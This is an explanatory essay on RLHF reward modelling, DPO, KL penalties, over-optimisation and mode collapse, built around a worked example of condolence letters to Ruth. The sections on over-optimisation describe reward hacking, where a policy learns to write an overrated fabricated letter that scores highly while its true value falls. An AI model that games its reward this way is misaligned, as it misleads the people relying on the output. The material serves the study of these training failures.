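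The Bradley-Terry loss reduces raters' disagreement to one number and loses information about how strongly they feel. Suppose one letter to Ruth says that her father is with God. If 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer it to a secular version and 40 strongly dislike it, the religious letter scores higher by log(60/40) = 0.41. But if the 60 would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from it and the 40 would each lose 5, the average reader would be worse off by 1.4 units. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, when raters differ in ways the data do not record, this training in effect ranks responses by a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards winning many head-to-head votes. The ranking also depends on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

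Wang and colleagues tried to preserve the disagreement by replacing the scoring layer with a small network that produces a range of possible scores. These scores fell into separate clusters for 38% of responses on which people roughly agreed about helpfulness, and for 63% of those on which they were polarised. The model averaged 66.2% across several benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for a conventional model trained on the same data. However, it was built on the inner layers of a finished reward model that already scored 64.3%, so it improved on its starting point by only about 2 points. The spread of scores was most useful for choosing which comparisons to skip. When the model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When it had to choose every time, penalising responses with widely spread scores added less than half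 a point.

Another approach is to say in the prompt what this particular user wants, since the score depends on the prompt as well as the response. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models use this information. They had language models write four responses to the same request in different styles, along with four prompts that each made one style the right choice. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models preferred the matching response in 70% of pairs and ranked it first of the four only 49% of the time.

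Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by giving each response a score. Suppose three raters read a short letter, a warm one and a vivid one. The first ranks them short, warm, vivid; the second warm, vivid, short; and the third vivid, short, warm. Each rater is consistent, but by two votes to one the group prefers short to warm, warm to vivid and vivid to short. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, because the short letter would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three letters the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one. A model that reads two letters together and picks the better one can reproduce the cycle, but its choices don't determine which of the three letters to send.

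## How the score changes the model, and how it can mislead

A reward model can rank the letters to Ruth, but it doesn't change the policy, the model that writes them. Developers have to use the scores, either to choose among finished responses or to train the policy. The calculations below use the same four letters, with original probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 and reward-model scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and −1.

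### Picking the best of several

Best-of-n needs no training. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 4, the user receives A or B unless all four samples are C or D, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. The chance of a good letter rises from 60% to 97%. The user receives D only if all four samples are D, about once in 2,000 tries.

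The drawback is the extra computation, because the model writes four letters for every one it delivers. Best-of-n also can't deliver a letter that the model doesn't write. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of writing E, the letter that is better than any of its references. Four samples will include E only 0.4% of the time, however high E scores.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers can do most of that work once, during training, by using the winning samples as reference answers. For each prompt, the model writes four letters, the reward model picks one, and ordinary SFT raises the probability of that letter. The average push on each logit is still the response's share of the references minus its current probability. That share is now the response's chance of winning, which is 49% each for A and B, 2.5% for C and 0.05% for D.

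The training here is supervised, but the information about quality comes from the reward model. B becomes more likely because the reward model gave it a high score, whereas SFT on A made it less likely. So in the claim that SFT alone can't teach a model to judge quality, "alone" must mean without any evaluation of the model's own samples.

Filtering also discards information. C and D both usually lose, and the winning letters don't show that C is merely dull while D is false. In the first update, SFT on the winners pushes C down more than D because the model writes C more often.

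### Learning from the losers too

The policy gradient uses the score of every sample. The average reward is now 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.55. The push on A is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × (1 − 0.55) = +0.135.

| Response | Score | Push from SFT on A | Push from SFT on best-of-4 winners | Push from the policy gradient |
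|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the reference | 1 | +0.70 | +0.19 | +0.135 |
| B, the equally good paraphrase | 1 | −0.30 | +0.19 | +0.135 |
| C, dull but acceptable | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.0375 |
| D, the fabrication | −1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.2325 |

The relative values within a column matter more than its overall size, since doubling every score would double the last column. Under the policy gradient, the paraphrase rises exactly as fast as the reference, and the fabrication falls the most even though it is the least likely of the four.

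Training can't average over every possible response, so it estimates the average from samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an extra output to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. It also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra output. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each response's score. The standard version then divides the result by the spread of the group's scores.

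If a GRPO group contains one copy of each letter, its average score is 0.35. C scores slightly above that, so training on this group makes C a little more likely, even though C scores below the policy's true average of 0.55. Errors like this tend to cancel over many groups, but they make training on scores noisier than it appears in the table.

### A charge for moving away

Repeated often enough, these updates would leave only A and B. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the policy to move far from the model that it started as. The reward for a response y becomes

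r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y)),

where p(y) is the starting model's probability for y, π(y) is the current policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If A's probability doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, its reward would fall by 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

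Training has nothing left to change once every response earns the same penalised reward. Setting the expression above equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the result is about 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.03 for D. A's penalised reward is then 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and D's is −1 + 1.72 = 0.72.

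A weaker penalty gives the scores more influence. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. If we add E, which has a starting probability of 0.1% and a score of 2, the best policy with β = 1 still writes E less than 1% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it writes E 97% of the time. A learned reward can therefore make a letter common even if no reference answer contained it. In practice, the policy must produce E by chance, perhaps once in 1,000 samples, before training can reinforce it.

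### Training on comparisons directly

One reader of Goldberg's essay had asked whether a supervised loss on preferences could replace RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published the following month, is such a loss. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / p(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting it in gives a loss that a developer can compute from a comparison and two language models:

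loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/p(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/p(y_l))).

Suppose the rater in the first comparison prefers B to D, and β = 1. The policy still equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that B wins is 0.5. The update raises B's logit by 0.5, lowers D's by 0.5 and doesn't change the other two. If 88% of raters prefer B to D, the updates cancel out on average once B is about 15 times as likely as D, up from twice as likely in the starting model. The best policy under the KL penalty has the same ratio, with probabilities of 0.40 for B and 0.027 for D.

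With unlimited data, DPO and RL with a reward model have the same target. They can still produce different models, partly because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons while RL keeps scoring new samples. DPO has no separate scorer, but it still learns about quality from judgements of which response is better.

### A score that keeps rising

Now suppose the reward model scores one letter wrongly and the rest accurately. The language model also has a 0.1% chance of writing letter F, in which the sender quotes advice that Ruth's father supposedly gave him over the garden fence. The conversation never happened. Raters saw no letter like F, but they liked remembered sayings in other letters, so the reward model gives F a score of 3, when its true value is −2. This example leaves out E to keep the sums simple.

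| n | Chance that best-of-n delivers F | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.26 | −0.90 |

A little selection helps a great deal because it removes D and most of C. After that, only rare letters are left to find. Further selection finds F as readily as E, because the score doesn't separate letters that are rare because they are excellent from those that are rare and overrated. Researchers call the fall in true value over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

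Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. They had this "gold" model label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold model to measure true quality.

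They plotted quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

RL: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The first formula, for best-of-n, peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The second formula, for RL, falls off more slowly, although RL moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement.

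Gao and colleagues suggest different causes for the two constants. If a score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, then half of any gain in the score is real and half is luck, so the score overstates progress. With bell-shaped errors, however, this can't make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, as with F. This can happen when the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

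*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that the reward model's error depends on the optimisation. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of response, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate scorer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it in RL, DPO and best-of-n, and notes that it can begin before training has gone through the data once.

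### How much optimisation the comparisons support

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and those trained on more data held up better under optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Larger policies gained less from the reward but didn't over-optimise any more than smaller ones.

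Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m random responses lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help anyone choose well among more than that. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting policy is at most

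σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the share of responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. Moving the policy further than the comparisons justify brings no benefit and risks harm.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score each model reached with best-of-n rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, a fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but doesn't establish the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%.

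Their rule for the penalty is that the divergence K should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons supports 0.69 more units of divergence. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is roughly log n, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can draw about twice as many samples.

Both studies use a large reward model in place of people. They can therefore measure how far a small reward model departs from the large model's labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If hurried raters had approved of D, the gold score would have risen as the letters got worse. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the result of RL by reweighting samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

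### Remedies

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, and a strong penalty would keep F rare. With β = 1, the best policy writes F about 1% of the time, whereas with β = 0.1 it writes almost nothing but F. But the penalty also limits movement towards good letters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

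Another approach is to correct the reward model as the policy changes. Once the policy starts writing letters like F, raters can see them and mark them down. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, would add b × d × log k to the gold score in RL. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, but hadn't tested this.

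In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind took this approach much further. They updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 comparisons. To choose which responses to compare, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model and picked the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across those networks. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

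Even with fresh labels, earlier versions of the method improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for a response was its predicted chance of beating another sample, minus one half, so B would get +0.38 against D and D would get −0.38. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment couldn't detect a policy that had learned to raise that model's scores while giving people worse responses.

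*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise describes repeated, lightweight updates to the reward model, using information from inside the policy. Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and treat its scores with more caution. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced over-optimisation. The paper on Wasserstein regret describes a method for finding a policy that performs well under a range of plausible rewards. Even with these methods, people still need to check the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to evaluate the finished model with human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

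### Fewer kinds of letter

Training on scores can narrow a model's output even when the scores are accurate. If the model always writes the same letter, Ruth won't notice unless several of her colleagues also use the model.

A trained reward model rarely gives two letters exactly the same score. Suppose it gives A 1.1 and B 1.0. That gap predicts that 52% of raters will choose A, which is nearly a tie. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies A's odds against B by exp(0.1/β). With β = 1, the factor is 1.1, and the policy nearly reproduces the raters' split. The factor rises to 7.4 with β = 0.05 and to about 22,000 with β = 0.01. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the same effect with two synonyms. People may not care which one a sentence uses, but the optimal policy picks one of them nearly every time.

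GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the narrowing comes from the objective, so a better optimiser would only reach the narrow solution more exactly. They add that when two responses have equal scores, the penalty preserves the starting model's imbalance between them. If that model wrote A 50 times as often as B, the best policy will too, whatever the penalty's strength β. Their remedy raises the reward of good but unlikely responses by just enough to cancel the imbalance. They report that it increased diversity without lowering quality.

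Without a penalty, the policy gradient makes such an imbalance worse. Its update to a response is proportional to the response's current probability, so the more common of two equally good letters gains probability faster. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to this feedback and proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of the probability. Wu and colleagues found the same division by probability in SFT and tried to remove it.

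Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of diversity in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from an SFT model and 16 from the same model after PPO. The PPO model's summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure of diversity, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no clear difference.

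Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each. PPO reduced this kind of diversity slightly, but best-of-16 with the same reward model did not, so the reward model can't be the whole cause. Strengthening the KL penalty made summaries of the same post less diverse, the opposite of what its second purpose would suggest. This evidence comes from short summaries. In early tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

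SFT can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs more than training on preferences does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks two versions of the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and RL. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
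|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |

A third version, which went straight from pretraining to RL, kept 93% of its variety. All the RL used verifiable rewards, which a program computes, so DPO is the only stage here that used preferences. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct version and by only 4 in the Think version, probably because the Think version had little left to lose.

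Skobelev and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning brought models close to human levels of diversity. Much of the difference comes from the training data. They used answers from many people, while the Think version's SFT data came from just two other language models. SFT reproduces the variety in its references, and two models don't supply much. Skobelev and colleagues expect the narrowing from preference training, unlike that from SFT, to persist however much preference data developers collect.

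Some of the loss of variety was an improvement, since wrong answers are often wrong in different ways. On story prompts, 16 samples from the pretrained model contained about seven distinct stories, while 16 from the finished models contained fewer than three. Yet a model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The version trained only with RL kept nearly all its variety and won about half its comparisons, as expected, since it had not been rewarded for writing better stories.

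In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found that different models converge on the same answers. Their main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which they reported just two clusters of responses, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and nearly the same prompt. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

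Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the original threshold for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has compared it with how much people's own answers would converge. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that developers can't restore diversity solely through changes made when the model is used, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse. At least some of the alternatives therefore seem to survive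 training, and a user who wants an unusual letter may only have to ask for one.

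## Why training a scorer first can beat training the writer directly

With unlimited data, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same target policy, and DPO reaches it without a separate scorer or new samples. But Swamy and colleagues point out that the developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model first, and that published comparisons tend to favour doing so.

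It is hard to see what the reward model contributes. Suppose raters have compared 90,000 pairs of letters. A reward model trained on those comparisons can't know more about the raters' taste than the comparisons and the pretrained model reveal, and DPO starts with both. If the policy then writes new letters and the reward model scores them, nobody has consulted a rater, so the scores contain no new information about what raters want. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let T stand for the raters' taste, D for the comparisons and r for the reward model trained on them. Then, for a given pretrained model,

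I(T; r) ≤ I(T; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training the reward model can lose information but can't add any.

Training a reward model first can produce a better writer than training the writer directly, even when both methods use the same comparisons, and this is puzzling. The advantage would be easy to explain if the reward model added judgements that the direct method lacked. For example, a developer who has only demonstrations and then collects 90,000 comparisons has learned something new about quality.

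### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. Any policy π can serve as a scorer if we take the log-probability of a response as its score, r_π(y) = log π(y | x). Training the writer directly means choosing, from the set Π of available policies, the one whose scores best explain the raters' choices:

π̂ = argmax over π in Π of Σ log σ(r_π(y_w) − r_π(y_l)).

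The two-stage method first makes the same choice among a set R of reward models:

r̂ = argmax over r in R of Σ log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

It then looks for the policy with the highest average r̂ plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its responses.

By the theorem, the two methods return the same policies if R contains exactly the scoring functions that the policies in Π can express, and both stages find the true optimum. Fitting the scorer and training the policy directly then optimise the same objective over the same functions, so they have the same solution, r̂ = log π̂. The policy that maximises average reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)). Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), the second stage returns the policy that direct training had already found.

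A second theorem uses a KL penalty instead of entropy. Under it, the two-stage method matches DPO as long as Π includes the best possible policies. The earlier calculation, in which both methods made letter B about 15 times as likely as letter D, is a special case of this result.

An earlier version of the paper included a similar result for demonstrations. In self-play, a model learns to tell reference answers from its own samples, and no rater takes part. The simplest, linear form raises the log-probability of the reference and lowers that of a response the model has just written. This looks as if it should teach the model what to avoid, but on average the lowering has no effect, because

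Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

In the example, the model writes A 30% of the time, and each time the update lowers A's logit by 0.70. The other 70% of the time it writes something else, and lowering that response's probability raises A's logit by 0.30. The two effects cancel on average, leaving only the ordinary SFT update. Other forms of self-play weight the samples unequally, so their updates can differ from SFT's.

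### The same comparisons, used in two ways

To test whether the routes also coincide in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Their data came from Stiennon and colleagues. They started every model with SFT on human-written summaries and had about 93,000 human comparisons for further training.

In one arm of the experiment, the policy trained directly on these comparisons with DPO. In the other, a reward model trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with one extra layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. Both arms trained the policy with the same loss and settings, so only its data differed. Neither used a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. Swamy and colleagues call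 the second arm "online" because it learns from the policy's own samples, although they drew those samples in a single batch.

GPT-4o compared the finished models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
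| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes through the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on scored samples, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on scored samples, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training a reward model first added about 6 points to the win rate at both model sizes, with the same starting point and number of training steps. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 6-point gap that appears at both sizes is probably real. The small difference between the last two figures for the larger model may be chance. In the earlier version of the experiments, the gap was 10 to 12 points and stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons.

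### Explanations that fall short

The theorems must therefore leave out something that matters in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations, some from earlier work and some of their own, before settling on a sixth.

One explanation is that fresh samples are valuable because they show the policy's current mistakes. The researchers reply that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons. In principle, a developer could calculate the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples. This shows that samples are not logically necessary, but a practical method might still need them, and the researchers didn't test that separately.

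Another explanation is that DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so it can't directly control how far the policy drifts on other responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But they cite work in which adding a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples improved DPO without closing the gap, and they used the same penalty formula in both arms.

Perhaps, then, scored samples make the best policy easier to find even if they are redundant, just as filling in a few squares of a sudoku helps the solver even when the original clues already determine the answer. If so, more samples should help more. Nearly tripling the number of posts on which the policy wrote and the reward model scored raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

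Swamy and colleagues also found evidence against the explanation that reward models help by making better use of varied data. The human comparisons included summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset in which both summaries in each pair came from the SFT model and GPT-4o picked the winner. With this dataset, ordinary DPO reached 56.8%, and adding a round of scored samples raised that to 65.2%. The gain of 8.4 points is close to the 9.6 points in the main experiment, which used the more varied data.

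However, the gap between the two arms that started from the SFT model shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summary that GPT-4o had already labelled. If that is right, a scorer helps most when it judges kinds of response that the comparisons covered poorly.

The last explanation is that reward models generalise better to new responses than policies do. The experiments supported this, but better generalisation to unfamiliar text can't be the underlying cause, because the reward model was already better on held-out comparisons from the original source. On these, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave the raters' choices a likelihood of 0.593, where chance would give 0.5. A policy used as a scorer gave them 0.567 without a reference model and 0.526 with DPO's usual one.

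Part of that difference may come from the training settings. The researchers trained the reward model at ten times the learning rate they used for the policies, although they had chosen the lower rate because DPO performed better with it. Most of DPO's shortfall also appeared when they added the reference model, not when they replaced the separate scorer with a policy.

### A simple scorer and a complicated writer

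Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap. If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, the rule behind the raters' choices may be easy to learn from a limited number of comparisons, even when the best writer's behaviour is not.

The letters to Ruth show why the writer's task is more complicated. A scorer needs to know only that A and B are good, C is dull and D is false. A policy has to choose one word at a time, and the value of a word depends on everything that might follow. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a formula for this value under a KL penalty of strength β:

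q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)].

Here E is the average over the tokens the starting model might write next, and the value of the last token is the score of the whole response.

With the original probabilities and scores and β = 1, the first word "Ruth" has a value of 1, which is B's score, because only B begins with it. Likewise, "Please" has a value of 0.4 because only C begins with it. But "I" can lead to A or D, so its value is log((0.30e¹ + 0.15e⁻¹)/0.45) = 0.66. If the starting model wrote D as often as A, the value of "I" would fall to 0.43, even though neither letter had become better or worse. The policy must learn values like these for every word of every letter, and they depend on both how good the letters are and how likely the starting model is to write them.

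DPO has to learn the complicated policy directly from the comparisons. The two-stage method learns the simple scorer from the comparisons, then computes the policy without further judgements. According to Swamy and colleagues, this narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple scorer.

Suppose a policy has learned to avoid invented memories in letters that open with "I was" but still writes them in letters that open with "Dear Ruth". If the comparisons include no "Dear Ruth" letters, this policy fits them perfectly. A scorer could learn the same distinction, but marking down invented memories in any letter is a simpler rule. If the scorer learns that rule, the policy trained on its scores will avoid invented memories after either opening.

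A third theorem makes the idea precise. Let R_sim be a set of simple reward models and Π(R_sim) the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. If the available policies include all of Π(R_sim), the two-stage method returns the same policy as direct training restricted to Π(R_sim). The researchers know of no other practical way to impose that restriction.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find a simple scorer. In these experiments the reward model and the policy were the same size, so the reward model could have learned rules as complicated as the policy's. The explanation assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Many experiments support this, but researchers disagree about why it happens.

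### Testing the explanation

If the gap exists because writing is harder than judging, it should disappear on tasks where writing is only slightly harder. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which requires almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons, the reference summaries and the verdicts. Adding a round of training on scored samples after DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries.

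The result agrees with the prediction, but the short task also differs in other ways. The researchers drew the 25 samples at a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most probable words. With only two words to choose, many of the 25 summaries may have been identical, which would leave the reward model little to rank.

The other test made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account. Neither the policy nor the reward model saw the reference summary. Scoring a summary exactly would in effect require the reference text, and a model that had that text could simply output it. Scored samples did not improve the average ROUGE-L score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358. This result fits the explanation too, but it could also simply mean that a reward model doesn't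 help when it can't predict the quantity it is supposed to measure.

Varying the size of the reward model gave more direct evidence that judging summaries is simple. When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote the summaries, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among them about as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy either, but a larger policy did produce better summaries. Based on the effect of size that Stiennon and colleagues measured, the accuracy of the two reward models should differ by about 4 points. That difference may be too small to matter when choosing among at most 25 samples. It could matter more under heavy optimisation, where Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better.

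### Rival accounts

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges the idea that a policy makes a poor scorer because it has to learn to write. It proves that a policy can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a million tries could therefore learn to rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

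The researchers confirmed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of right and wrong routes, a one-billion-parameter policy wrote no correct routes, but when used as a scorer it picked the right one in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model.

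The policy learned to judge almost perfectly but still couldn't write well. This rules out one version of the argument, that fitting the comparisons with a policy is hard because the policy must become a good writer in the process. It also means that a developer who wants a good writer can't rely on fitting the comparisons alone.

The paper's explanation is instead the policy's sensitivity to wording. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four preferred responses that agreed with a statement and four rejected ones that disagreed, trained on these, and then tested the scorers on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Policies used as scorers were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training on one wording had pushed the ranking of other wordings in the wrong direction. SFT on letter A similarly lowered the probability of B as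 a side effect. The difference was less extreme with ordinary chat comparisons. Separate reward models usually did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The two accounts make different predictions for very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect no gap between the two methods when a response is a single token, because the writer has nothing to plan. But the paper on implicit rewards proves that, even with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, a separate scorer can generalise to unseen tokens while the writer can't. The small gain on two-word summaries therefore favours Swamy and colleagues, but the evidence is weak because the samples may have lacked variety.

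Shi and colleagues identify another possible cause: one of the models may be unable to represent what it needs to learn. If the reward model can represent true quality but the policy can't represent the best writer, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, even with unlimited data. If the reward model is the weaker one, DPO has the advantage. They tested both cases with a version of GPT-2, using an existing model of harmlessness as the true standard. The two-stage method did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

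They also read some of the Pythia results as signs that the policy was too small. This could matter to developers because a gap caused by limited data should close as they collect more comparisons, while a gap caused by a small policy would remain.

Shi and colleagues calculate how much a simple standard of quality could help when data is limited. In their setup, a response has d measurable features, but its quality depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink to about k log d / n, while DPO's can't fall below about d/n when n is large. They cite evidence that a reward model may need only about 4% to 8% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

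The proof concerns an artificial task with two-token responses, and achieving the best rate requires searching for the right set of features, which may be impractical. The efficient alternative guarantees an error of about √(k log d / n), which is too high to prove an advantage at the dataset sizes where DPO's limit applies. In the paper's experiments, reward models learned more than DPO from small sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

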